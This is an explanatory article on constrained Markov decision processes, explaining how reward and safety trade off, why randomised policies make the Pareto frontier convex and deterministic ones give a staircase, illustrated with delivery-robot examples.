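# Trade-offs between reward and safety in constrained Markov decision processes, and why the Pareto frontier can be non-convex

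## What is the frontier between reward and safety?

The frontier between reward and safety is the set of best trade-offs open to a planner that wants high reward and a low chance of harm. These aims often conflict. For example, a delivery robot that cuts across a busy junction makes more deliveries in a day than one that goes round it, but has more accidents. Researchers in operations research, control engineering and reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its choices by trial and error) study such conflicts with a model called the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. A planner can use this model to find the highest reward compatible with a given level of safety. Plotting that reward against the level of safety gives a curve, whose shape depends on how the planner measures safety and which plans it may use.

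### States, actions and policies

A Markov decision process (MDP) models a sequence of choices with partly random results. The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) define an MDP by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward for each move, the transition probabilities, and a probability distribution over starting states. At each step, the planner observes the current state, picks an action, collects a reward, and moves to a new state. The probabilities of reaching each new state depend only on the current state and the action. The word "Markov" refers to this condition, which means that how the system reached its current state does not affect what happens next.

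The planner usually cares about the whole run, and the common way to add up its rewards is the discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is the discount factor, with 0 ≤ γ < 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 10, and a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now. Because the run is random, its return is too, so the planner maximises the expected return.

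A policy is the rule the planner uses to pick actions. Policies differ in what information about the past they can use and in when they can randomize.

| Class of policy | What the action may depend on | When the planner draws lots |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary deterministic | The current state | Never |
| Stationary randomised | The current state | At every visit, with the same probabilities each time |
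| Markov | The current state and the time step | At every step, with probabilities that may change over time |
| History-dependent | All states and actions so far | At any step, or never |
| Lottery | The result of one initial draw, plus whatever the drawn policy uses | Once at the start; again later only if the drawn policy itself randomises |

A deterministic policy fixes one action for each state or, if the planner has memory, for each history. A lottery policy picks one of several policies at random at the start of a run and follows it to the end. It differs from a stationary randomised policy when a run revisits a state, because the stationary policy draws its action again on each visit.

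Stationary deterministic policies, the simplest class, have practical advantages. Grand-Clément points out that history-dependent policies can be hard to store and deploy, and that randomised ones can be hard to explain, for instance to a doctor whose patients' treatments would be chosen at random. Stationary deterministic policies are also finite in number. With ten states and three actions in each, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049.

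When a planner cares only about reward, some stationary deterministic policy is optimal, whether the planner discounts future reward or maximises its long-run average. Kallenberg (2013) recalls this standard result in *Derman's book as inspiration*. The planner therefore gains nothing by using its history or randomising its actions. Once it must also respect a limit on something other than reward, the result no longer holds in general, and the choice of policy class can affect what the planner achieves.

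### Two ways to measure safety

A CMDP adds such a limit. In general form the problem reads:

maximise R(π) over all permitted policies π, subject to S(π) ≥ d,

where R(π) is the expected reward of policy π, S(π) is its safety and d is the level of safety that the planner demands. A problem may have several limits at once, but one is enough for everything that follows here.

Of the two common choices for S, expected cost is the older and more general. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) gives the usual version, in which every step carries a cost as well as a reward, and the expected discounted sum of the costs must not exceed a threshold. The cost might be fuel, wear, or minutes above a temperature limit. Lower cost means more safety, so S can be defined as minus the expected cost to put it on the same scale as other safety measures.

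The alternative is the safety probability, the probability that a run never meets an unsafe state. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025) gives the example of requiring at least half of all runs to avoid a certain state forever. This requirement applies to the whole of an infinite run. A few steps may be enough to show that a run has failed, but no finite number can show that it has succeeded, because it may still reach the unsafe state later.

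Expected cost and safety probability can rank policies differently. Suppose one policy causes ten units of damage in one run out of a hundred, while another causes one unit in ten runs out of a hundred. Both have an expected cost of 0.1, but their safety probabilities are 0.99 and 0.90. A planner minimizing expected damage should be indifferent between them, but one minimizing the chance of any damage should choose the first.

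A standard way to turn the safety probability into a cost, used by Berducci and Grosu, is to assign a cost of 1 when the system violates a safety requirement and 0 otherwise, and to end the episode at the first violation. Without discounting, the expected total cost is then the probability of a violation. With discounting, it is a weaker measure because later violations count for less. For example, with γ = 0.99, a violation at step 300 contributes 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. A policy that is certain to fail at that step would therefore meet a limit of 0.05 on discounted cost.

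Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems*, avoid this distortion with long-run averages. They study a controller that tries to reach a goal without first entering a forbidden set, which they assume is absorbing, meaning that a run that enters it never leaves. Each step scores 1 if the run is outside the forbidden set and 0 if it is inside. Over an endless run, the average score tends to 1 if the run never enters the set and to 0 if it ever does, however late. The expected average therefore equals the safety probability, with no discounting. If a real system carries on after an accident, the modeller can add a yes-or-no flag to the state to record whether one has happened.

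Both measures thus become expected sums or averages over a run, and the convexity results for planners that may randomise freely depend on this.

The modeller also has to decide what counts as unsafe. *Stochastic Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Planning Against Adversaries* (2026), on motion planning for robots, trades expected cost against a failure probability that includes runs in which the robot never reaches its goal. A robot that stays parked always fails under this definition, but it would count as safe if safety meant only avoiding collisions and nothing ran into it.

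### Three routes for a delivery robot

The running example is a hypothetical delivery robot that leaves its depot by one of three routes. Each route has an expected reward and a safety probability, which in this example is the chance that the robot completes the trip without an accident.

| Route | Safety probability | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 2 |
| B | 0.95 | 5 |
| C | 0.90 | 10 |

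This problem can be modelled as an MDP with only three states: depot, delivered and accident. The robot's only choice is which route to take from the depot, and the route determines the probabilities of delivery and accident. The reward for each route is an average over all runs, including those that end in an accident. If the robot receives a reward only when it arrives, the reward for a safe trip along C must be about 11.1 for the average to be 10.

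One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on both safety and reward and strictly better on one of them. None of the three routes dominates another, since each step from A to B to C gains reward and loses safety. Route B would dominate a fourth route with safety 0.93 and reward 4 because B is both safer and higher in reward. A planner that compares routes only on safety and reward would have no reason to take the fourth route.

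The achievable set contains every pair (safety, reward) that some permitted policy attains. The Pareto frontier is the set of achievable pairs that no other achievable pair dominates. If the robot must commit to one route, the achievable set has three points, all on the frontier. *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2025) gives a small example in which the objectives are the chances of reaching several target sets, and the achievable set is a filled area with infinitely many frontier points along its edge.

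A planner with a safety requirement reads the trade-off through a function, V(d), the highest expected reward of any permitted policy with safety of at least d. For the robot that must commit to one route:

- V(d) = 10 for every d up to and including 0.90;
- V(d) = 5 for d above 0.90 and up to 0.95;
- V(d) = 2 for d above 0.95 and up to 0.99;
- above 0.99 no route qualifies, and the problem has no solution.

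V cannot rise as d rises, because a stricter safety requirement can only remove policies from the permitted set. The best permitted policy may also be safer than required. At d = 0.92, for example, the best permitted route is B, which has a safety of 0.95.

The graph of V can include points that are not on the Pareto frontier. On a flat stretch of the graph, only the right-hand end is a Pareto point, since it offers the same reward as the rest of the stretch with more safety. In the example, the Pareto points are the three routes, and the flat stretches between them show how much safer the best route is than each threshold requires.

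### What "convex" means here

A frontier is called "convex" when the region on and below the graph of V is convex, even though the curve itself is the graph of a concave function. This region consists of every pair that some achievable pair equals or beats on both reward and safety. It is convex if the straight line segment between any two of its points stays inside it. Its upper edge then bulges away from the origin or runs straight. Because V is concave, some sources call the same frontier concave.

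When the frontier bulges outward, each additional unit of safety reduces the achievable reward by at least as much as the unit before it.

On a staircase frontier, by contrast, the best reward stays constant as the safety threshold rises, then drops suddenly. For the single-route robot, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 does not change the best reward, but raising it from 0.90 to 0.901 halves it. The region below the staircase is not convex, because no single route reaches the midpoint between routes B and C. That midpoint has a safety of 0.925 and a reward of 7.5, but the best reward at that threshold is 5. The steps here arise because the robot must commit to one route without randomising. Other causes of non-convexity lie in how the planner states its safety requirement.

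### Why safety enters as a limit

The constrained model predates its use for safety. *Constrained discounted stochastic games* (2021) traces the theory to Derman and Klein, and Kallenberg regards a chapter of Derman's 1970 book *Finite State Markovian Decision Processes* as the starting point for MDPs with additional constraints. Kallenberg developed the finite case further from the late 1970s, largely with linear programming. Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) gave the field a unified treatment. It considers a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, a low probability of loss and high throughput, and minimises one cost subject to limits on the others. Reinforcement learning researchers adopted the model later. Ni and Kamgarpour (2025), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, present it as a natural way to build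 safety into a learning problem.

An alternative to a safety limit is to subtract a penalty for harm from the reward and maximise the difference, but the result then depends on the size of the penalty. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, make this objection to methods that treat safety as one more objective to weigh against the rest, because whether the final policy is safe enough depends on the weights. Suppose the robot's owner sets the penalty at 50 units of reward per accident. Route C scores 10 − 0.10 × 50 = 5, route B scores 2.5 and route A scores 1.5, so the planner picks C and has an accident on one trip in ten. If the owner thought one accident in twenty trips was the most that anyone would tolerate, the penalty of 50 did not specify that limit. Setting d = 0.95 specifies it directly and rules out C however much reward it earns.

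Weights are harder to set when there are more requirements. Berducci and Grosu note that a realistic driving task may involve more than 200 requirements, from traffic rules to comfort, and that their relative importance is far from obvious. In their example, a cart balancing a pole must pass under a hanging obstacle, which requires tipping the pole out of its comfortable upright position without letting it fall or touch the obstacle. They treat a fall or collision as a violation that spoils the whole episode, and improve comfort only when safety and reaching the target allow it. A single weighted score can produce that ordering only if the weights are chosen well.

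Optimising for reward first and then discarding unsafe policies can miss the best safe policy. Li and colleagues warn of this in problems with several kinds of reward, where an unsafe policy may beat the best safe policy on every reward. The same problem arises in the robot example, which has only one reward. Optimising for reward alone yields only route C, which fails the 0.95 limit. Discarding C then leaves no route, even though B meets the limit.

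Under a safety limit, a policy gets no credit for being safer than the threshold requires. The limit constrains an average over runs or the share of runs that go wrong, so it does not guarantee that any single run will be safe. Many of the algorithms that Ni and Kamgarpour review guarantee the limit only on average over the course of training, so individual policies along the way may violate it. The frontier describes only what policies achieve in the model once they have been found, so it leaves out accidents during training.

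Setting a limit still requires deciding how much safety to demand. For the single-route robot, raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.96 cuts the best reward from 5 to 2, while raising it from 0.96 to 0.99 does not reduce it further. An owner who solved the problem only at 0.95 would not know about either of these effects.

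## When is the frontier convex, and how does a planner trace it?

The frontier between reward and safety is convex whenever the planner may use lotteries and measures both reward and safety as expected values. Suppose the planner draws policy π₁ with probability p and policy π₂ with probability 1 − p. The lottery's expected reward and its safety are weighted averages:

R = pR(π₁) + (1 − p)R(π₂)

S = pS(π₁) + (1 − p)S(π₂)

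As p rises from 0 to 1, the pair (S, R) moves along the straight line from π₂ to π₁. The achievable set is therefore convex, because it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. This argument applies to expected cost and the safety probability because both are expected values, but it does not apply to every measure of safety. For example, the worst possible outcome of a lottery is the worse of the two policies' worst outcomes, not their weighted average.

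For the delivery robot, the argument removes route B from the frontier. If the owner draws route A with probability 5/9 and route C with probability 4/9, the result is:

safety = 5/9 × 0.99 + 4/9 × 0.90 = 0.95

reward = 5/9 × 2 + 4/9 × 10 ≈ 5.56

Route B has the same safety but a reward of only 5, so the lottery dominates it, although neither A nor C does so alone. Varying the odds between A and C gives the whole frontier:

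V(d) = 10 − 88.9(d − 0.90), for d between 0.90 and 0.99.

Each extra percentage point of safety now reduces reward by about 0.89 units. Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.901 halves the reward of a robot that must commit to a single route, but reduces the reward of a robot that can use lotteries by less than 1%. The safety of 0.95 is an average over the routes the lottery might pick. Once it picks route C, the robot has a 10% chance of an accident.

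The robot's frontier is a single straight line, but a convex frontier can also bend. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) gives a small example with two targets. The controller can try for target 1, which succeeds with probability 0.6, try for target 2, which succeeds with probability 0.8, or take a gamble that ends at one target or the other with probability 0.5 each. Plotted as (chance of target 1, chance of target 2), the frontier runs straight from (0, 0.8) to (0.5, 0.5) and then drops steeply to (0.6, 0). Raising the chance of target 1 by 0.1 lowers the chance of target 2 by 0.06 before the bend and by 0.5 after it.

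A planner can reach some points between two corners without a lottery. *Markov Decision Processes with Sure Parity and Multiple Reachability Objectives* (Berthon, Katoen and Winkler, 2024) describes a game show in which a contestant rolls dice to win a bike and a surfboard. One plan wins the bike for certain and the surfboard with probability 1/3, and another wins the surfboard for certain and the bike with probability 1/3. Choosing between these plans with a fair coin wins each prize with probability 2/3. The contestant can get the same odds by choosing a particular die and rolling it once. The dice already provide enough randomness, but in the robot's case no single route lies on the line between A and C.

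A planner with memory also doesn't need the initial draw if it can randomise at each step. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, recall that for every lottery over policies there is a single policy that produces the same distribution over runs. At each step, this policy plays each action with the probability that the lottery would have played it after the same history. History-dependent randomised policies therefore have a convex achievable set too.

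### Counting visits

The lottery argument gives the shape of the frontier, but it does not find the policies on it. Comparing policies one by one soon becomes impractical as the number of states grows. The standard method works with the frequencies of states and actions instead. For a discounted problem, the occupancy measure of a policy is a table with one number for each state s and action a:

m(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ × P(the run is in state s and takes action a at step t).

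A policy's occupancy measure m(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times it takes action a in state s, where a visit at step t counts as γ^t. The policy's expected return is the sum of r(s, a) × m(s, a) over all state-action pairs, where r(s, a) is the reward for taking a in s. Expected cost is the same sum with costs in place of rewards. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected discounted reward and cost, even if they choose actions differently.

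Suppose the delivery robot now works day after day. Each morning at the depot it can drive fast, for a reward of 10, or carefully, for a reward of 6. A fast day ends in a breakdown with probability 0.25, and the robot then spends the next day in the workshop, where it earns nothing and incurs a cost of 1. Careful days never end in a breakdown. The discount factor is 0.8, and the owner wants the expected discounted number of workshop days to be at most 0.5.

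The occupancy measure has three entries: f for fast days, c for careful days and w for workshop days. They cannot take just any values, because the robot can leave a state only as often as it starts there or arrives there. For each state s, this gives a flow equation:

Σₐ m(s, a) = μ(s) + γ × Σ P(s | s′, a′) m(s′, a′),

where μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, P(s | s′, a′) is the probability that action a′ in state s′ leads to s, and the sum on the right runs over all pairs (s′, a′). For the robot, which starts at the depot, the equations are:

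- depot: f + c = 1 + 0.8 × (0.75f + c + w);
- workshop: w = 0.8 × 0.25f = 0.2f.

Together they reduce to 1.2f + c = 5. The three entries always sum to 5 because 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 5.

The owner's problem is now a linear program, meaning a problem in which both the quantity to maximise and all the constraints are linear:

maximise 10f + 6c, subject to the flow equations, w ≤ 0.5, and f, c, w ≥ 0.

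Substituting c = 5 − 1.2f turns the reward into 30 + 2.8f, so the robot should drive fast as often as the limit allows. Since w = 0.2f, the limit caps f at 2.5, so c = 2 and the reward is 37. Always driving carefully earns 30, while always driving fast earns 41.7 but exceeds the limit, with 0.83 discounted workshop days.

To turn the solution back into a policy, the planner normalises the frequencies in each state:

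π(a | s) = m(s, a) / Σₐ′ m(s, a′).

On each depot day, the robot should therefore drive fast with probability 2.5/4.5, or 5/9, and carefully otherwise. It can take any action in states that the solution never visits.

This procedure finds the best policy of any kind, including those that use the whole history. Denardo and colleagues state that, in a finite discounted problem, the tables that satisfy the flow equations are exactly the occupancy measures of all policies, and that stationary randomised policies alone can produce every one of them. The frontier is therefore convex even if the planner must use a stationary policy, provided it may randomise at each visit. This can fail outside the discounted setting. The result also assumes a fixed starting distribution, and the limit applies only to the expectation at the start of the run. For a robot that has just broken down twice, the expected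 number of further workshop days may well be more than 0.5.

### Adding a flag for accidents

The owner could reach the same reward and cost with a lottery. With probability 0.6 the robot always drives fast, and with probability 0.4 it always drives carefully. Always driving fast gives f = 4.17 and always driving carefully gives c = 5, so the lottery has f = 0.6 × 4.17 = 2.5 and c = 0.4 × 5 = 2, as before. The probability of driving fast is 0.6 in the lottery but 5/9 in the stationary policy, because a robot that always drives fast is at the depot less often.

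If the robots run forever, however, 40% of those under the lottery never break down, whereas every robot under the stationary policy eventually breaks down with probability 1. The occupancy measure determines expected discounted totals but not the probability that something never happens.

The remedy is to record in the state whether the run has met an unsafe state. *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker, 2012) describes the general construction. The modeller makes two copies of every state, one for runs that have not yet met an unsafe state and one for runs that have. The first time a run meets an unsafe state, it incurs a cost of 1 and moves to the second set of copies, where it stays and incurs no further cost. The expected total cost is then the probability of ever meeting an unsafe state, so requiring safety of at least d means limiting that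 total to at most 1 − d. In the workshop example, the lottery now has an expected cost of 0.6 and the stationary policy has an expected cost of 1.

A flag in the state that records whether one type of event has happened doubles the number of states, and flags for n types multiply it by 2ⁿ. The flag lets a stationary policy drive differently before and after an accident. A stationary policy on the original states would have to drive the same way in both cases, even though caution after an accident can no longer improve that run's safety score.

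The new cost must not be discounted, or late accidents would count for too little. But without discounting, the expected number of visits to a state can be infinite. Etessami and colleagues handle this for problems where reaching any target ends the run. They remove every state from which no target is reachable, then write one balance equation for each remaining state, much like the flow equations above. They prove that stationary randomised policies can again achieve every combination of target probabilities that any policy can. For the robot choosing among three routes, the two targets are "delivered" and "accident".

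Some planners discount reward but not safety. The lottery argument still applies to them, since reward and safety are both still expected values. But the simple linear program no longer works, because one table of frequencies no longer gives both values.

### Corners, edges and a single coin

In the workshop example, the optimal stationary policy randomises only at the depot, since the workshop offers no choice of action. Even in models with thousands of states, some optimal stationary policy randomises in at most one state. This is because a linear program that has an optimal solution has one with no more positive variables than constraints, not counting the requirement that variables be non-negative. The planner's program has one flow equation for each state and one safety limit. Every state that the run visits needs at least one action with a positive frequency, which leaves at most one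 positive frequency for a second action in some state.

Denardo and colleagues credit the general result to Feinberg and Shwartz, who proved in 1996 that a discounted problem with K limits has an optimal stationary policy using at most K more actions than a deterministic policy would. Alternatively, the planner can choose at random among at most K + 1 stationary deterministic policies. Denardo and colleagues add that these policies can form a sequence in which each differs from the next at only one state. With a single safety limit, the planner therefore needs only two deterministic policies that differ at one state. It can choose between them at random once at the start, or choose between their two actions at random on every visit to that state, with suitably different probabilities.

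The solutions of the flow equations form a polytope, a body with flat faces and finitely many corners, and each corner is the occupancy measure of a stationary deterministic policy. Reward and safety are linear functions of the occupancy measure, so they project the polytope onto a polygon, and the frontier is part of the polygon's boundary. Every corner of the frontier comes from a corner of the polytope, but some corners of the polytope map to points off the frontier. Route B, for example, is a deterministic policy, so its occupancy measure is a corner of the polytope, but its point is below the line from A to C.

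Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) prove in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that in discounted problems, the policies at neighbouring corners of the frontier differ in the action at just one state, except when there are exact coincidences in the rewards and transition probabilities. With ten states and three actions, only 20 policies differ from a given policy at one state, so a planner at one corner has at most 20 candidates for the next instead of 59,048. The paper's algorithm solves one ordinary MDP to find a first corner, evaluates all the policies that differ from it at one state, keeps the best trade-offs among them, and repeats the search from each new corner. The number of rounds equals the number of corners. The proof assumes that every state has a positive probability of being the starting state.

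With two objectives, the planner completes the frontier by joining neighbouring corners with straight lines. With three or more, the frontier is a surface, and the planner must also work out which corners belong to the same face.

Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, establish the same geometry for long-run averages. They assume that under every stationary policy the system settles into a single group of recurring states, wherever it starts. They also give a formula for the coin. Suppose a lottery picks policy 1 with probability p and policy 2 otherwise, and the two policies differ at one state. A stationary policy matches the lottery's averages if, on each visit to that state, it takes policy 1's action with probability

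α = pν₁ / (pν₁ + (1 − p)ν₂),

where ν₁ and ν₂ are the long-run shares of time that the two policies spend in that state. In the workshop example, a robot that always drives fast has four depot days for every workshop day on average, so ν₁ = 0.8. One that always drives carefully never leaves the depot, so ν₂ = 1. To match an even lottery between them, the robot should drive fast with probability 0.4/0.9, or 4/9. It then breaks down on one depot day in nine and spends a tenth of its time in the workshop, which is halfway between 0.2 and 0.

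One application is a sensor that reports on a moving system over an unreliable radio link. Each transmission uses energy, but the receiver's estimate gets worse the longer it goes without a successful update. The planner wants both a low average error and few transmissions. As long as the error does not grow too fast for the link, the best policy for any fixed penalty per transmission is a threshold rule: the sensor waits until a set number of steps have passed since the last successful update, then transmits. Every corner of the frontier comes from such a rule, so the planner can trace the curve by evaluating one threshold after another, without solving any MDP.

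In a numerical example with a two-link pendulum and a channel that delivers 30% of transmissions, Luo and Pappas found that the same threshold rule was optimal for every penalty per transmission between 108.7 and 178.1. A planner who tried several penalties in that range would get the same policy each time. They also tried a penalty that rises steeply once the sensor transmits in more than about 60% of steps. The best policy then lay on an edge between two corners, so the sensor had to mix two neighbouring thresholds.

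### Tracing the curve

The most direct way to trace the frontier is to solve the linear program repeatedly with different limits. For the robot with three routes, the planner might set d to 0.90, 0.91 and so on up to 0.99, and plot the best reward each time. Because the frontier is convex, the straight line between two neighbouring results never lies above it, and a lottery can achieve every point on that line. If the grid skips a corner, the plotted curve lies slightly below the true one. The method also requires solving a full linear program for each point. Forejt and colleagues note that this limits the size of the systems engineers can analyse, and that the method works badly for events with a deadline, such as an accident within the first hundred steps.

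Their alternative comes from probabilistic model checking, a field that develops automatic methods for verifying properties of systems with random behaviour. It replaces the constrained problem with a series of ordinary MDPs, each of which maximises a weighted sum of the objectives. For two objectives, it proceeds as follows:

1. Maximise each objective separately. This gives the two ends of the frontier.
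2. Take two neighbouring points, and choose weights that give them equal scores.
3. Find the policy with the highest weighted score. If it scores no better than the two points, the line between them is part of the frontier. If it scores better, it gives a new point on the frontier between them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each new pair of neighbours, until the possible error is small enough.

Each weighted problem also gives an upper bound on the weighted score, and no achievable point lies beyond the corresponding straight line. The true frontier lies between these outer lines and the lines that join the points found so far, so the planner knows how large the error could be.

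For the robot with three routes, maximising reward alone gives route C, and maximising safety alone gives route A. If one unit of safety is worth 88.9 units of reward, both routes score 90. Route B scores 5 + 88.9 × 0.95, or about 89.4, which is less than 90, so the procedure stops after three solutions and returns the line from A to C. If route B had a reward of 7, it would score 91.4 and become a corner. The planner would then check between A and B, and between B and C, in the same way, find nothing better, and stop.

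Each weighted problem has only one objective, so some deterministic policy is optimal for it. Forejt and colleagues find this policy by value iteration, which starts with a rough estimate of every state's value and improves it by repeatedly looking one step ahead. The method also tracks each objective's total separately, which gives the point to plot. To reach a target between corners, the planner picks one of the deterministic policies at random at the start of the run. In one of their examples, two policies reach a pair of states with probabilities (0.4, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.9). If the planner requires a probability of at least 0.7 for the second state, the highest it can get for the first is 0.3, by picking the first policy with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3.

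Forejt and colleagues report that their method ran up to 150 times faster than linear programming on their benchmarks and could analyse models more than ten times as large. They built it into PRISM, a free program for probabilistic model checking. Berthon and colleagues name Storm and MultiGain as other tools that compute such frontiers efficiently.

### A robot short of time

*Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs* (Verscht, Mertens and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows both the method and a modelling trap. A robot must cover a distance of 5 with a budget of five time units, and each step takes one unit. A fast step covers a distance of 2 and has a 30% chance of breaking the robot, while a slow step covers 1 and has a 5% chance. The planner wants both a high probability of reaching the goal and a high expected amount of leftover time.

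Three deterministic policies form the corners of the frontier. The values below follow from the formulas and rules of the model.

| Policy | Probability of reaching the goal | Expected time left |
|---|---|---|
| Slow until the last step, then fast | 0.857 | 1.29 |
| Fast, slow, fast | 0.665 | 2.64 |
| Always fast | 0.49 | 2.81 |

Moving from the slow policy to the mixed one gains 1.35 units of time and lowers the probability of success by 0.19. Moving from there to "always fast" lowers it by almost as much, 0.175, but gains only another 0.175 units of time. A planner trading probability of success for time should therefore make the first move long before the second.

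Verscht and colleagues set a target of about 0.74 for the probability of success and 2.09 for the time left. No deterministic policy meets it. Their method uses weighted sums to find the policies at the two nearest corners, then randomly picks the slow policy with probability 0.4 or "fast, slow, fast" with probability 0.6.

Measuring expected time left favors risky policies because it counts the time a robot leaves unused when it breaks. A robot that always drives fast and never breaks takes three steps and has two units of time left. The expected time left for always driving fast is higher, at 2.81, because a robot that breaks on the first step leaves four units unused. This also explains why "fast, slow, fast" beats "slow, fast, fast". Both succeed with probability 0.665, but taking the risky step first makes the failures happen sooner. The frontier is correct for the model, but an owner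 who cares about spare time only on successful trips would need a different measure.

### When there are too many corners or states

Even with two objectives, the frontier may have too many corners to list. Etessami and colleagues construct models with n states whose frontiers have at least n^(k log n) corners for some constant k, which grows faster than any fixed power of n. In these models, choosing a policy means choosing a path through a network, and each link on the path affects the chances of reaching two targets. Earlier work on shortest paths showed that networks with two kinds of length can have this many best trade-offs. Many practical problems have far fewer corners, and Forejt and colleagues usually needed few rounds in their experiments.

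A planner can avoid this difficulty by computing an approximate frontier. Etessami and colleagues show how to compute a set of achievable points that contains, for every achievable point, one that is worse by at most a factor of 1 + ε in each objective. The computing time grows polynomially with the size of the model and with 1/ε. The planner must choose ε carefully, however, when one objective is the probability of staying safe. With ε = 0.01, the set may include a policy with a safety probability of about 0.980 in place of one with 0.99, which means about twice as many accidents.

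The number of states causes a separate problem, because these methods must store values for all of them. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues avoid this in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (2025) by simulating randomly chosen policies. They represent each deterministic policy by a 32-bit number. When a simulated run reaches a state with a choice, they pick the action by applying a hash function to the policy's number and the state. A hash function is a fixed rule that turns its input into a seemingly random number, so the same policy always gives the same action in the same state, and the computer never has to store the policy as a table.

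The simulations yield an estimate and a margin of error for each policy's performance on each objective. The planner takes the pessimistic end of every margin and joins the resulting points into a convex frontier, using random choices between policies to reach the points in between. In the experiments, this frontier lay within the achievable set with 90% confidence. The planner can't get a comparable upper bound in finite time, because the sample may have missed a much better policy.

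D'Argenio and colleagues compared the method with exhaustive tools on 40 problems. They measured accuracy as the factor by which the sampled frontier must grow to cover the true one, so a factor of 1 means a perfect match. The ranges in the table cover the different settings of their method.

| Problem | Objectives | States | Exhaustive tool | Sampling | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles, small | 3 | 1,160 | 0.1 s | 1.8–4.4 s | 1.29–3.09 |
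| Deep sea treasure, medium | 2 | 532,000 | 3.8 min | 2.4–22 s | 1.35–1.71 |
| Energy-aware scheduling, large | 2 | 10.7 million | 15 min | 5.6–13 s | 7.30–18.7 |
| Deep sea treasure, large | 2 | 26.1 million | over 1 hour | 2.5–28 s | 1.71–3.08 |
| Breakable bottles, large | 3 | 40.6 million | over 1 hour | 9.8–28 s | 43.5–117 |

On the small problem, the exhaustive tool was faster than sampling and gave an exact answer. On the large ones, sampling gave an answer within half a minute, but the quality varied widely. Each experiment tried fewer than 10,000 policies, so sampling could easily miss good policies when they were rare. Adding objectives can cause as much trouble as adding states. The exhaustive tool exceeded its one-hour limit on a problem with six objectives and only 317 states, while sampling took between 10 seconds and 8.4 minutes and came within a factor of 1.42 at worst.

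## Why does forbidding randomisation turn the frontier into a staircase?

A finite model has only finitely many stationary deterministic policies, so a planner restricted to them can achieve only a finite set of points. In *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018) contrast this set with the one achieved by all policies in a discounted problem. That larger set is the convex hull of the same points, the smallest convex region that contains them.

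Without randomisation, V(d) is the highest reward among the separate points with safety of at least d. As d rises, V(d) stays constant until d exceeds the safety of the policy that attains it, then drops to the reward of the best remaining policy. The table compares the staircase for the three delivery routes with the best lottery.

| Safety threshold | Best single route | Best lottery | Loss from committing to one route |
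|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Just above 0.90 | 5 | Just under 10 | Almost 5 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 5.56 | 0.56 |
| Just above 0.95 | 2 | Just under 5.56 | Almost 3.56 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The loss is largest just after each drop, then shrinks along the flat stretch because the lottery's reward keeps falling while the single route's stays constant.

Route B is the best single route for every threshold above 0.90 and up to 0.95, yet it never maximises a weighted sum of reward and safety. Suppose one unit of safety is worth w units of reward. Route B scores at least as well as route C only if 5 + 0.95w ≥ 10 + 0.90w, which requires w ≥ 100, and at least as well as route A only if 5 + 0.95w ≥ 2 + 0.99w, which requires w ≤ 75. No weight meets both conditions. Pareto points that maximise some weighted sum, such as routes A and C, are called supported, and the rest, including route B, are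 called unsupported.

### Three risky jobs

Choosing a route is a single decision. With several decisions, the staircase has more steps, and the best policy can change in less obvious ways. Suppose the robot passes three customers in turn, and each offers an optional job that pays well but may damage the robot.

| Job | Reward | Expected damage | Reward per unit of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
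| 2 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 12 | 3 | 4 |

Rewards and damages add up, and the owner limits the total expected damage. The robot can take or skip each of the three jobs, so it has eight stationary deterministic policies.

| Damage limit | Best deterministic choice | Its reward | Best randomised reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No jobs | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Job 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | Job 2 | 10 | 11 |
| 3 | Jobs 1 and 2 | 16 | 16 |
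| 4 | Jobs 1 and 3 | 18 | 20 |
| 5 | Jobs 2 and 3 | 22 | 24 |
| 6 | All jobs | 28 | 28 |

The stairs go up here because raising the damage limit loosens the constraint. To find the best randomised policy, the planner takes jobs in order of reward per unit of damage until the next one would exceed the limit, then takes that job with the probability that uses up the remaining damage allowance. At a limit of 5, jobs 1 and 2 use 3 units. Taking job 3 with probability 2/3 uses the other 2 and adds 8 to the reward on average, for a total of 24.

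A deterministic planner has to choose whole jobs whose total damage stays within the limit. Job 1 has the best ratio of reward to damage, but at a limit of 5 the planner does best by skipping it. When the limit rises from 1 to 2, the planner drops job 1 for job 2, and when it rises to 3, the planner brings job 1 back. The choices at limits 2, 4 and 5 are unsupported, since a randomised policy earns more with the same expected damage.

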